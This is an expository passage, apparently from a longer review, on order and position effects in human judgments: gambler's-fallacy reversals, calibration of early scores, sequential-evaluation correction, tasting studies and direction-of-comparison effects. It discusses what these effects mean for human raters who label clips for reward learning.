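These studies control for differences in quality better than the Olympic studies do. Chen and colleagues could compare pitches by location. They also estimated each asylum judge's general leniency without using the decision in question, which avoids the artefact that affects short rounds of diving.

Contrast could produce the same reversals. The gambler's fallacy shapes what a judge expects before seeing the next case, whereas contrast changes how the case looks once the judge has seen it. If contrast were responsible, a very strong case should affect the next decision more than one that barely succeeded. For asylum and loans, the previous decision predicted the next one, but the measured strength of the previous case did not reliably improve the prediction, which favours the gambler's fallacy. But umpires were slightly more likely to reverse themselves after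 an obvious strike, and Chen and colleagues accept that they can't rule out contrast.

The similarity account does not easily explain why asylum judges showed about three times as much reversal when consecutive applicants had the same nationality, while in the experiments by Damisch and colleagues a shared nationality pulled scores together. The form of the answer may explain the difference, since two approvals in a row are a more obvious run than graded scores of 8.5 and 8.7. None of these studies collected both yes-or-no decisions and graded scores for the same items, so this remains a guess.

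In reward learning, the gambler's fallacy would make each answer depend on the previous answer, even if the previous clip had no effect on how the new one looked. A person who compares each new clip with the one before, and has preferred the newer clip five times in a row, may lean towards the older one the sixth time. If the agent really is improving, this bias would hide some of its progress.

### Predicting the direction in a new task

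When raters give graded scores, knowing that two robot clips look alike is not enough to predict confidently which way the first clip will shift the second clip's score. Perceived similarity changed the direction of this effect in experiments that manipulated it, but it did not predict the result in diving, and the best gymnastics data show no average effect.

Reversal is a more reasonable guess for yes-or-no decisions, since it appeared in all three settings that Chen and colleagues studied. It was largest where the right answer was unclear. A designer might expect reversal when people accept or reject clips one at a time, especially clips of middling quality, though raters don't have an immigration judge's caseload or an umpire's training.

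Anyone who plans to correct for carry-over has to measure its direction first, for example by showing a clip to some raters after a strong one and to others after a weak one. In the worked example, correcting for assimilation when the raters were contrasting would roughly double the false gap between the two equal clips.

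## Why judges avoid extreme scores early in a series

Carry-over needs a previous item, so it can't affect the first performance in a series. But the judge must score that performance before seeing the others. If the first gymnast gets a 10, the judge has no higher mark for a better one later.

### Mapping performances onto a scale

Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, explain what happens at the start of a series by calibration: the judge is still working out how to turn performances into scores. One rule that a judge might use comes from the psychologist Parducci's range-frequency theory. It scores a performance by where it falls between the worst and the best in the same context:

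range value = (S − Smin) / (Smax − Smin),

where S is the judge's impression of the performance, and Smin and Smax are the impressions left by the worst and the best. A performance halfway between the two gets 0.5. At the start of a series, though, the judge has seen neither extreme and can only guess at them.

A misjudged early score does more harm at the ends of the scale. Suppose a professor gives the first student in a day of oral exams an A, and the third student is far better. The professor can only give another A, so two very different performances get the same grade. A B for the first student would have left room for a higher grade. Unkelbach and Memmert argue that judges dislike such inconsistencies and therefore avoid extreme grades until they know the range of performances.

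If they are right, the effect of coming early should depend on how good the performance is. Suppose a judge with a scale from 1 to 5 pulls early scores towards the midpoint:

score = 3 + s(v − 3),

where v is the score the performance deserves, and s is 0.5 at the start and 1 once the judge has calibrated. An excellent clip that deserves a 5 gets a 4 if it comes early. A terrible clip that deserves a 1 gets a 2. A clip that deserves a 3 gets a 3 wherever it appears. Good items therefore lose by coming early and bad items gain. A reward model fitted to these scores would rank the early 5 below a later clip that deserved 4.5.

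Antipov and Pokryshevskaya note in their survey of explanations for order effects in song contests that calibration makes later judgments more extreme, not necessarily more positive. Because most finalists are good, more extreme scores in a contest can look the same as more positive ones.

Unkelbach and Memmert give one everyday example for each half of the prediction. In the German version of the television show *Come Dine With Me*, five hosts each cook dinner on a different, randomly assigned weekday. Over 210 weeks, Monday's host won much less often than the others. In 1,836 matches in Germany's top football league, referees showed far fewer yellow cards (the warning for a serious foul) in the first 15 minutes than later. The football data are weaker evidence because players may commit fewer serious fouls at the start.

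### Tests with referees, examiners and gymnastics judges

Unkelbach and Memmert also describe an experiment in which referees from the German Football Association judged ten filmed fouls. Experts had chosen fouls with about a 50 per cent chance of deserving a yellow card. Half of the referees saw them as a series, in the order of a match, and gave cards for 36.4 per cent. The other half judged each foul on its own, in random order, and gave cards for 47.3 per cent. Both groups judged the same fouls, so the effect seems to depend on whether the judge thinks of them as one series. But a referee who imagines a real match may also hold back cards to keep the players calm, a motive unrelated to calibrating a scale.

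Unkelbach, Ostheimer and colleagues (2012), in *A calibration explanation of serial position effects in evaluative judgments*, tested good and poor performances separately. They showed 85 students and 16 professors videos of real oral exams, in series of six, and compared the grades for the same exam in first and fifth position. As predicted, good exams got worse grades on average in first position than in fifth, and poor exams got better ones. No good exam received an A in first position, but 11.5 per cent did in fifth. Poor exams failed 22.4 per cent of the time in first position and 30.6 per cent in fifth. If about half of the judges saw each kind of exam, as these percentages suggest, the differences come to about six As and four fails, so the average grades are better evidence.

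Contrast could explain the exam results without any avoidance of extremes, and Zorn and Unkelbach (2023) consider it as an alternative to calibration in *Do People Avoid Extreme Judgments in the Beginning?* The judge has no earlier exam to compare with the first one. In fifth place, a good exam may look better after weaker ones, and a poor exam may look worse after stronger ones.

According to decision by sampling, another rival explanation, people judge an item by its rank among the examples that come to mind. A referee compares the first foul of a match with every foul they remember, including some severe ones. They compare later fouls mainly with milder ones from the same match, so the later fouls look worse. This explanation also predicts moderate early scores.

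To separate calibration from these other explanations, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012), in *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, removed the earlier items. Everyone judged the same gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Twelve of the 21 people who expected to judge only that performance chose "bad" or "good", compared with 5 of the 20 who expected a series of eight. Neither group had seen an earlier performance, so contrast with one can't explain the difference. The sample is small, however, and if two of the 12 had answered "average", the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

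*Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (2023) offers less direct support from high-stakes legal decisions, which became more lenient over a series. The trend persisted across breaks, which counts against tiredness as the cause, and was stronger among experienced decision-makers. Unkelbach and Memmert had suggested that experts might show larger calibration effects because they care more about consistency. But calibration predicts that decisions will become more extreme in both directions, not steadily more lenient.

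### Showing judges the range first

If judges avoid extreme scores because they don't know the range of performances, showing them the range beforehand should help. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015) tested this with youth handball coaches in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*. Each coach graded 20 videos of children at a talent trial, in a new random order, on a scale from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). Some coaches graded a dribbling course and others a short gymnastics routine. Before starting, about half of the coaches watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier trial.

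The table shows how often the 56 coaches in the analysis gave a 1.0 or a 5.0.

| Test | Preview of the range? | Videos 1–10 | Videos 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dribbling | No | 2 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Dribbling | Yes | 11 of 150 | 9 of 150 |
| Gymnastics | No | 5 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| Gymnastics | Yes | 15 of 130 | 14 of 130 |

Coaches without the preview gave 7 extreme grades in the first half and 17 in the second, while those with it gave 26 and then 23, so the early shortage disappeared. In the first ten videos, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant for both tests. Fasold and colleagues also compared the grades from gymnastics coaches without the preview with an even spread of extreme grades, and the shortage just missed significance (p = 0.06).

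These results are encouraging, but they rest on only the 7 per cent of grades that were 1.0 or 5.0. When Fasold and colleagues also counted the second-best and second-worst grades as extreme, the early shortage of extreme grades remained for dribbling but disappeared for gymnastics. Their tests also treat 150 grades from 15 coaches as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

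More importantly, the study counted extreme grades without checking whether the right children received them, so a preview that made coaches bolder but no more accurate would have produced the same table. The preview may also have shortened calibration without removing it. Earlier work by the same group suggests that calibration lasts about nine or ten judgments. Because the preview shows the range of an earlier trial, it can help only if the new performances cover roughly the same range.

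### A model of scores given in sequence

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, turn the start-of-series problem into a statistical model. They assume that the items have a true ranking and that the judge scores each one by comparing it with those seen so far. If item t has rank r among the first t items, counting from the worst, its score is

y = x(t, r) + noise,

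where x is a function that gives a higher score to a higher rank at the same position. In the version they use for correction,

x(t, r) = r / (t + 1).

The first item has no earlier items to be compared with, so it scores 1/2 whatever its quality. The second scores 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. The tenth can score anything from 1/11 to 10/11, so later items can receive more extreme scores.

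Wang and Pananjady prove that r/(t + 1) is the optimal score for an item that ranks r among the t items seen so far, if the order is random and the judge wants the smallest average squared error in estimating each item's place in the whole series. This is because t items drawn at random divide the scale, on average, into t + 1 equal gaps.

In their account of calibration, Unkelbach and Memmert attribute moderate early scores to a wish to avoid inconsistency. But a judge without that wish would also start in the middle, because that is the best guess. The experiment in which participants expected either one performance or eight doesn't decide between these explanations. Someone who expects eight gymnasts may understand "good" to mean good among the eight, and "average" is a sensible answer after seeing only one.

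### Circles on a screen

Wang and Pananjady tested the model on workers from the online platform Prolific, who saw a series of circles one at a time and estimated where each ranked by size in the whole series. The workers chose from ten bins, from the smallest 10 per cent to the largest 10 per cent, and could not change earlier answers. They earned more for accurate answers. Circle size is easy to judge, so most errors should come from memory or from the use of the scale.

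In the first experiment, 240 workers saw five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two smallest circles received lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest received higher scores, though its change was smaller. Calibration predicts this pattern. But larger circles got higher scores even when shown first, which the simple model rules out. The workers had seen example shapes in the instructions and knew the size of their screens, so they already had some basis for judging the first circle.

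In the second experiment, workers' use of the scale depended strongly on the circles they had seen earlier. Two groups of 25 workers scored the same five large circles in positions 6 to 10. One group had first seen five small circles and gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10. The other had already seen the same large circles in positions 1 to 5 and gave them an average of 6.78 the second time. Direct carry-over from the previous circle can't explain this gap. From position 7 onwards, both groups had just seen a large circle, so the entire difference would have to come from position 6, where the groups' scores would need to differ by 11 points on a ten-point scale.

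The lower scores in the second group were appropriate because the instructions asked for a circle's place within its own series, and the correct average there was 5.5. Reward-learning software might wrongly treat 8.99 and 6.78 as measurements on the same scale. Raters may adjust less than these workers did if their instructions describe each score in absolute terms.

Wang and Pananjady also prove that, with four or more items, some order will always make the scores contradict the true ranking, even without noise. Consider two series, with 1 as the worst item and 4 as the best:

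- In the order 1, 3, 4, 2, the last item is better than the first and has rank 2 of 4, so x(4, 2) must be above x(1, 1).
- In the order 4, 1, 2, 3, the last item is worse than the first and has rank 3 of 4, so x(4, 3) must be below x(1, 1).

Both can hold only if rank 3 gets a lower score than rank 2, which is impossible under the model. This conflict arises because the first item gets the same score in both series, although it is the worst in one and the best in the other.

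The third experiment tested for such contradictions in practice. Fifty workers saw five circles in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, so the last circle was slightly larger than the first but followed three much larger ones. Only 10 of the 50 gave the last circle a higher score than the first. Another 50 workers saw the order 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and 49 of them correctly gave the first circle a higher score than the last.

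### Correcting the scores by insertion

The correction finds the ranking whose predicted scores have the smallest sum of squared differences from the actual scores. The program doesn't have to compare every possible ranking, of which there are more than 3.6 million for even ten items, because each item's predicted score depends only on its position in the series and its rank among the items so far. It can therefore deal with one item at a time. For item t, it finds the value of r/(t + 1) nearest to the score and inserts the item at place r in a list that runs from worst to best.

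Suppose a judge scores four clips in the order A, B, C, D, and their true ranking from worst to best is A, D, B, C. The scores include a little noise.

| Clip | Score | Possible noiseless scores | Nearest | List after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1/2 | A |
| B | 0.70 | 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3 | A, B |
| C | 0.72 | 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 | 3/4 | A, B, C |
| D | 0.43 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 2/5 | A, D, B, C |

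A scored 0.50 only because it came first. D has the lowest raw score, 0.43, but that is closest to 2/5, which means second-worst of four, so the program places D above A and recovers the true ranking.

The same procedure can damage scores that were already correct. Suppose an experienced judge knows the usual range and gives the two worst clips, in positions 1 and 2, accurate scores of 0.2 and 0.4. The program compares the second clip's score with the two expected values, 1/3 and 2/3. Since 0.4 is nearer to 1/3, it places the second clip below the first, even though the raw scores had them in the right order.

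Wang and Pananjady account for a judge's experience by assuming the judge has already seen n0 items, which changes the predicted score to r/(n0 + t + 1). With n0 at 2, the predicted score for the second clip is 2/5, which matches its score of 0.4, and the program keeps the two clips in the right order. The larger n0 is, the less the program changes the raw ranking.

The correction had mixed results on the workers' real scores. In the first experiment, which used every possible order, the raw scores already gave a good ranking and the correction made it worse, especially when n0 was small. In the second, the correction beat the raw scores with n0 at 5 or 10 but did badly with n0 at zero. It also helped in the third. So the correction worked on orders that Wang and Pananjady had designed to expose the bias, but made the ranking worse when they averaged over all orders. They could see which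 values of n0 worked because they knew the true sizes of the circles. When the true answer is unknown, they suggest choosing the n0 that makes two judges' corrected rankings agree most closely, but they leave that method to future work.

### Guarantees and assumptions

If the scores follow the model without noise, the correction recovers the true ranking exactly. If the noise never exceeds δ and the items arrive in random order, the average distance between an item's estimated and true positions, as a fraction of the list's length, is at most a constant times δ. Wang and Pananjady prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the list is long and the noise is small. For an item at any particular position, their bound is larger by a factor of log n, where n is the number of items.

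Raw scores have no comparable guarantee because, under the model, the first item always lands near the middle of the raw ranking. It therefore misses its true place by about a quarter of the list on average, however careful the judge is. In simulations with 100 items, the correction greatly reduced errors at early positions.

These guarantees hold only if judges are honest and correctly place each new item among all the earlier ones. In the third experiment, after a series of only five circles, half of the workers in the harder group could not remember whether the first or the last was larger. The model also assumes that a score depends only on position and rank, which excludes carry-over from the previous item and any influence from the judge's earlier scores.

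That last assumption conflicts with the calibration account, in which judges want to stay consistent with their earlier scores. Wang and Pananjady acknowledge that a judge who notices an early mistake may keep to the same standard out of fairness. They recommend using the corrected ranking as a prompt to recheck doubtful cases, not as a replacement for the scores. They also consider careful correction less necessary in large marking jobs where the quality of the items changes slowly. In those jobs, an organiser can occasionally insert essays with known marks and tell markers when they drift.

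### Ratings and pairwise choices

Calibration matters most in designs where people rate single items as they arrive. A person who picks the better of two clips has no numerical scale to calibrate. Preferring B to A doesn't use up a top score, and a brilliant clip later in the session can't make that choice inconsistent.

In the third circle experiment, workers' scores could disagree with their direct comparisons. At the end, Wang and Pananjady asked the workers whether the first or the last circle had been larger. In the harder group, 25 of the 50 answered correctly, but 16 of those 25 had given the two circles scores that disagreed with their answer. A reward model would have received the wrong label from these 16 people's scores, but the right one from their comparisons. The group as a whole, however, did no better than guessing. Asking for a comparison is a reliable remedy only if the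 rater can see both items again.

Pairwise comparisons can have the same problem when raters must say how much better one answer is. A rater who is unsure what later pairs will look like may avoid "much better" at first, just as an examiner avoids giving an A early on. Recording only which answer won removes this distortion but discards the strength of the preference.

Judges also need a standard when they approve or reject single items, as the yellow cards show. A referee can be cautious by giving no card, but neither thumbs-up nor thumbs-down is obviously the cautious choice, so the calibration account does not predict which way early votes will lean.

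## Identical wines and the pull of the favourite so far

People who choose a favourite don't have to work out how to use a rating scale. But if they try the items one at a time, they have to remember the best one so far and decide whether each new item is better. These comparisons can create order effects of their own, which are easiest to see when all the items are identical, because any preference must then come from something other than quality.

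### The same wine in every glass

Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009), in *Order in Choice*, gave wine to 142 students and local residents in Ontario. Each person tasted two to five samples of a single wine, but expected them to be different wines made from one grape variety. The tasters had about 25 seconds for each sample, with 10 seconds between samples, and then named their favourite.

Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, 22 chose the first. In the longer series, the first sample was also chosen more often than the second and third. In series of four and five, the last sample was chosen more often than the ones just before it.

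In the Bradley–Terry model, 22 wins to 10 puts the first sample 0.79 log-odds ahead of an identical one, about twice the 0.4 bias in the earlier invented examples. But with only 32 tasters, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.5.

Mantonakis and colleagues also used a questionnaire to divide the tasters into more and less knowledgeable groups. Both groups favoured the first sample, but only the more knowledgeable group also favoured the last. About 30 per cent of that group chose the last sample in series of four and five samples.

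This second result is weak. Only 40 knowledgeable people tasted four or five samples, and about 12 of them chose the last one, compared with nine expected by chance. The significance tests checked only whether choices were spread evenly over all positions, so a strong preference for the first sample could produce a significant result by itself. The subgroup figures also contain an error, since the two groups who tasted five samples add up to 45 people, one more than the number who took part.

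*In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) examined longer series at real tastings and found an advantage for the last item but none for the first. It used the records of 136 tastings at a shop in New Zealand, each with seven whiskies and about 30 people. The last whisky scored 8.59 out of 10 on average and the middle one 8.16. Position accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in scores. The shop's manager chose the order and tended to put stronger whiskies later. The analysis adjusted for strength and age, but the manager may also have put better whiskies later.

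### The pairwise-competition model

Mantonakis and colleagues proposed that tasters compare each new sample with their current favourite and keep the winner. Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, turned this idea into a formal model. The first item starts as the favourite. Each new item then replaces the favourite with probability

p(new) = (1 − π) × Q(new) / [Q(new) + Q(old)],

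where Q is an item's quality and π measures choice inertia, as the probability that the person simply keeps the favourite. If inertia doesn't settle the matter, the person compares the two items, and the better one is more likely to win. This comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model in different notation, with Q equal to exp(v).

If all the items are equally good, each new item beats the favourite so far with probability (1 − π)/2, where π is the inertia. Mantonakis and colleagues suggested that a favourite survives 70 per cent of comparisons with identical wines, which corresponds to an inertia of 0.4.

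Suppose a person tries six equal items. The first must win five comparisons to be the final favourite, while the last must win only one. With no inertia, the first item's chance is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, and the last item's is 1/2. With inertia of 0.6, each newcomer wins with probability 0.2, so the first item's chance is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and the last item's is 0.20. The table gives the chance for each position.

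| Position | No inertia | Inertia 0.3 | Inertia 0.6 | Inertia 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In the column with no inertia, every comparison is a fair coin toss, yet the last item is 16 times as likely as the first to end up as the favourite. Order can therefore have a large effect when the winner of each comparison stays to face the next item, even if no single comparison is biased.

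The effect requires noise, because a judge who always recognised the better item would end up with the best one wherever it appeared. But if one of six clips is better than the others by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, it wins 73 per cent of its comparisons. With no inertia, it ends up as the favourite 73 per cent of the time if it comes last and 21 per cent if it comes first.

Whether this affects a reward model depends on how the software uses the answers. If it fits the model only to the comparisons people made, equal clips should get equal scores given enough answers, because each comparison was fair. Order affects the model if the software treats the final favourite as the best clip, or infers that the favourite would beat every clip that earlier favourites beat. With that inference, the last of six equal clips gets five wins if it wins its only comparison, but just one loss if it loses.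 On average, that is 2.5 wins to 0.5 losses.

### What inertia explains

Canic and Pachur simulated the model with series of 2 to 20 items. Mantonakis and colleagues had attributed the first sample's popularity to a separate "first-is-best" bias, but in the simulations the first item had an advantage only with inertia. The table shows that without inertia, the first item does no better than the second, so starting as the favourite doesn't help by itself.

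Relative to chance, the first item's advantage was weaker in longer series and the last item's was stronger. This fits the whisky tastings. Differences in quality had the opposite effect, because by the end of a varied series the favourite is probably good and therefore harder to beat.

Canic and Pachur suggest that people who know more about the items have less inertia, which would explain why only the knowledgeable tasters favoured the last wine. But less inertia should also have weakened their preference for the first wine, and Mantonakis and colleagues found that, in series of two and three wines, knowledgeable tasters preferred the first more strongly than less knowledgeable tasters did.

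To fit the wine data closely with the original model, Mantonakis and colleagues also had to assume that a favourite's chance of surviving rose from 70 to 80 per cent for items that became the favourite later in the series. Even then, the model wrongly predicted a small advantage for the last of three samples among knowledgeable tasters. With so few people in each group, a close fit is not strong evidence for the extra assumption.

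Tests with identical wines also can't show what inertia does when a much better item arrives. In Canic and Pachur's formula, inertia of 0.6 limits every newcomer to a 40 per cent chance of replacing the favourite, however good it is. A newcomer nine times as good as the favourite would win only 36 per cent of the time. Under a fixed bias in log-odds, like the one in the earlier king-of-the-hill example, a large enough difference in quality overcomes the favourite's advantage. If that bias also gave equally good newcomers a 20 per cent chance, the same newcomer would win 69 per cent of the time. Inertia as Canic and Pachur define it could therefore keep a mediocre clip as the favourite for a long time, while a fixed log-odds bias would mainly affect comparisons between clips of similar quality.

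### When winning makes an item seem better

A favourite might also gain an advantage because each win makes the person like it more. *Order matters* (Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione, 2020) tested this idea in three experiments with 92 participants. People first rated how much they liked items such as snacks, films and music albums. They then saw three to six of these items one at a time, without knowing when the series would end, and chose their favourite. At the end, each participant received one of their chosen items, picked at random, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

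The experiments differed in whether participants could see the items again before choosing. In the first, they could not. In the second, they could uncover one item at a time, but this took extra effort and they did it in only 12 per cent of trials. In the third, all the items reappeared together.

Hu and colleagues' model assumes that people silently compare each new item with the best so far and then adjust both values:

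winner's new value = old value + δ
loser's new value = old value − δ

The final choice depends on these adjusted values and random noise. Unlike in the pairwise-competition model, an item that loses a comparison can still be chosen at the end. In the version that fitted best, the first item also receives δ, as if it had won a comparison.

A good item gains more if it appears early because it wins more comparisons. Suppose the best of four items has a rating of 70 out of 100, and δ is 0.59, the value Hu and colleagues estimated in their first experiment. If the item comes first, it receives the initial bonus and wins three comparisons, so its value rises to 72.4. If it comes last, it wins one comparison, so its value rises to 70.6.

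| Experiment | Could participants see items again? | Change in chance of choosing the best item, per later position | Estimated δ | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −1.5 percentage points | 0.59 | Wins and losses change values |
| 2 | Yes, one at a time | −2.0 percentage points | 0.29 | Wins and losses change values |
| 3 | Yes, all together | −0.4 percentage points, not clearly different from zero | Not applicable | Order has no effect |

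In the first experiment, moving the best item from first to sixth position would lower its chance of being chosen by about 7.5 percentage points. Hu and colleagues also tested a model in which an item's position mattered but its wins did not. They estimated that the model with adjusted values and a bonus for the first item described 63 per cent of people in the first experiment and 76 per cent in the second. In the third, the model without order effects described 97 per cent.

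Their model therefore fitted best when going back to earlier items was impossible or difficult, which suggests letting raters see both clips while they decide. The evidence for this contrast comes mainly from the model comparison, because the raw effects in the second and third experiments differ by only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. Hu and colleagues also didn't track eye movements, so they couldn't tell in what order participants looked at the items when all were visible.

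The experiments also tested a model in which the loser of each comparison drops out, much like pairwise competition without inertia. That model predicts that the best item does better when it comes late, the opposite of what happened. But Hu and colleagues did not add inertia to it. With inertia of 0.6, the clip that wins 73 per cent of fair comparisons would end as the favourite 57 per cent of the time if it came first of six and 29 per cent if it came last. The results are good evidence that a strong item benefits from coming early in this task, but inertia might explain the benefit without any change in how much people like the winner.

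### Silent comparisons and open choices

The silent comparisons had a small effect, less than half a point for a silent win. Hu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added a second bonus for the item a person openly chose at the end of a trial and let it carry over to later trials. This bonus was about 25 points in the first experiment and 14 in the second. It still appeared in the third experiment, which showed all the items together.

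Someone answering king-of-the-hill queries chooses openly every time, so this larger effect may be more relevant to reward learning than the silent one. However, part of it may not be a change in preference. The initial ratings were imprecise, and a person who chose a film over several others may have liked it more from the start than their rating suggested. They would then tend to choose it again, and a model that relied on the initial rating would count this as an effect of the first choice.

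### Memory and the moment of choice

As in the South Korean song contest, the newest item may benefit from being fresher in memory than the favourite. Canic and Pachur proposed testing this by giving people a distracting task between the last item and the choice.

In *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load* (Bhui, 2022), participants saw five abstract images and then picked a favourite without seeing them again. When they spent about ten seconds on a letter puzzle before choosing, the last image's share of choices fell from 25 to 21 per cent. In a separate experiment, puzzles between the images lowered the first image's share by the same amount. Even without puzzles, the first image's share fell from 25 to 18 per cent in the second half of that experiment, possibly because participants were tired.

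The changes are modest, but they occurred at the positions Bhui had predicted. The puzzles did not specifically reduce recognition of the first or last image in a memory test, so the changes can't simply be due to people forgetting those images.

Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI collaboration*, found a related pattern when people judged AI agents. In their second experiment, 93 participants played a target-catching game with two AI partners, one after the other, for three minutes each. They tended to prefer the second partner if they chose immediately, and the first if they filled in a questionnaire before choosing. The questionnaire asked about both partners, so it may have reminded participants of the first one as well as adding a delay.

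Whether forgetting helps or hurts an earlier item may depend on the item's quality. Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, argue that as people forget the details of an item, their judgment of it drifts towards the average for its category, so good items seem less good over time and bad ones less bad. If this applies to clips, a remembered favourite would seem worse over time when most clips are good but better when most are bad, as they are early in an agent's training.

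### Do people simply prefer whatever comes first?

Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, argue that people automatically prefer the first of two items. In their most relevant experiment, an experimenter at a Boston train station placed two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard, one after the other, and let commuters keep the piece they picked. Of those told to choose within about a second, 62 per cent took the first piece, compared with 51 per cent of those told to think about it.

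In Carney and Banaji's other two experiments, participants saw pairs of salespeople, teams or convicted criminals. A timed sorting test measured how quickly they associated each option with words such as "better" or "worse". Participants associated the first option more readily with "better", but when asked directly, they did not reliably prefer it. The first option gained even when both options were unattractive, as with the criminals. If going first had only made impressions more extreme, the first criminal would have fared worse.

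Carney and Banaji suggest that the first item may become the standard for judging the second. This mechanism would differ from inertia, which requires no comparison.

An earlier manuscript, *First is Best in Rapid Social Judgment and Consumer Decision*, describes six experiments. In one, 15 of 20 people in a hurry took the first sweet or pack of gum. All six found the predicted effect on quick choices or the timed test. However, five of the six p-values are between 0.01 and 0.05, and four of those five come from experiments with 20 to 42 people. Experiments that small should sometimes miss a real effect, so six successes in a row, most of them narrow, are a reason for caution.

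The evidence that hurrying matters is also uncertain. The manuscript reports a significant difference between the rushed and unrushed commuters, but the gap between 62 and 51 per cent is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

No other research group appears to have published a direct replication. The closest independent evidence goes against a general preference for the first item. Rigoli and Dolan (2018), in *Better than expected*, had 41 people each make 200 choices between a certain payment and a gamble with the same average payoff. One option appeared 1.5 seconds before the other, and participants had three seconds to answer after the second appeared. They chose the first option 50 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 49 to 52 per cent).

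Order still had a small effect through expectations. Participants knew whether they were in a block with low or high stakes, so they could tell from the first option whether a trial was better or worse than usual. They chose it about 52 per cent of the time when it was better than expected and 48 per cent when it was worse. In reward learning, raters might likewise favour a first clip that is better than they expected, although the second clip would also add new information, unlike the second option in this experiment.

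The case for a universal preference for the first item is therefore weak. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, which is longer than the rushed commuters took but too short for careful deliberation. The simplest test of whether such raters favour the first clip is to show them the same clip twice, as Mantonakis and colleagues did with wine.

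## Laboratory comparisons against a fixed reference

Showing raters the same clip twice would reveal a general bias towards the first or second showing, but it could miss a bias that depends on how two clips differ. Psychologists have found such a bias, called a direction-of-comparison effect.

### Direction of comparison

When people compare two items, they tend to ignore the features the items share and give the newer item's unique features more weight than the older item's, so the newer item gains only if its unique features are good. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya offered this effect as one explanation for why later acts do better in song contests.

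Suppose a rater watches two pairs of clips of a walking robot. Each good feature is worth 1 and each bad feature −1. The rater gives the newer clip's unique features full weight but multiplies the older clip's by 0.6.

| Pair | Both clips | Only the older clip | Only the newer clip | Newer clip's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stumble at the start | Straight back | Long, even strides | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
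| 2 | Robot reaches the finish | One foot drags | Arms flail | −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 |

Although the two clips in each pair are equally good, the newer clip wins 60 per cent of the time in the first pair and 40 per cent in the second if the lead is measured in log-odds. The order term that Davidson and Beaver added to the Bradley–Terry model can't capture this, because it gives the newer clip the same advantage in every pair. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the estimated order effect would be zero.

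A fixed reference can also bias the reward model against features the reference already has. Suppose the reference clip shows a straight back but not long strides. A new clip with a straight back gains nothing, because the feature is shared, while one without it loses 0.6. A new clip with long strides gains the full 1. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would assign more value to long strides than to a straight back, although the rater values them equally.

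Houston, Sherman and Baker demonstrated the effect in 1989 with pairs like those in the table. People tended to choose the second option when the unique features were good and the first when they were bad. In *Order effects in sequentially judged options due to the direction of comparison* (2003), Bruine de Bruin and Keren applied the same explanation to options that people judge one after another. Canic and Pachur's model uses repeated pairwise comparison, an idea they credit to these two papers. According to Discover's *and the last shall be first*, Bruine de Bruin found an advantage for later options in choices of apartments and romantic partners before finding it in contests.

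The effect also appears when people judge typicality rather than how much they like something. In *Direction of Comparison in Typicality Judgments*, Hodges and Hollenstein asked 82 students to compare film stars and 153 to compare members of a fraternity. Other people had rated the two people in each pair as equally typical of their group. The second person seemed less typical than the first when the pair's unique features were atypical, and more typical when those features were typical.

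Deliberation seems to reduce the effect. In *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges found a smaller effect in two studies of student election candidates and college courses when participants listed reasons for their opinions before rating the options. Their reasons suggested that they considered the unique features of both options, not mainly those of the second. A contractor who answers within seconds doesn't have time to deliberate in this way.

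Researchers disagree about whether people ignore shared features. *Subjective Importance of a Common Feature Decides Its Consideration in Multi-attribute Decision-making* describes mixed results, including an experiment in which adding the same feature to both options reversed people's preferences. If each feature adds a fixed amount to a clip's value, shared features cancel in the Bradley–Terry model, so ignoring them would not harm reward learning, but weighting the unique features unequally would.

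### How the question sets the direction

The wording of a question can also determine which item people examine and which they use as the standard. "Is tennis more exciting than soccer?" directs attention to tennis. *Asking comparative questions* reports four studies, with 118 students and 617 adults, in which reversing the direction of such questions substantially changed the answers and in some cases reversed which item came out ahead. In 1996, Wänke varied the wording and the order of the items separately and concluded that the wording mattered but the order alone did not. But only one of the three questions in that study concerned a preference.

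Two experiments in Stockholm tested preferences more thoroughly by having psychology students compare 24 pairs of everyday things, such as apple and pear or headache and stomach ache. In one experiment, 174 students completed sentences of the form "apple I like more than pear". They tended to prefer the first of two attractive things and the second of two unattractive ones. In the other, 168 students marked an arrow pointing to the thing they preferred, and the pattern disappeared.

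The sentences produced only a small effect, about a fifth of a step on a six-step answer scale for two equally liked things at the top of the scale. The students who used arrows also saw the items side by side, while the others saw one above the other. But an earlier experiment found the same pattern with sentences and a side-by-side layout, so the sentences are the more likely cause.

The question "Is the new clip better than the reference?" may therefore introduce a bias that "Which clip is better?" would avoid. But if raters watch the clips one after the other, neutral wording may not prevent the bias, because they may still treat the first clip as the reference.

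### Hellström's sensation-weighting model

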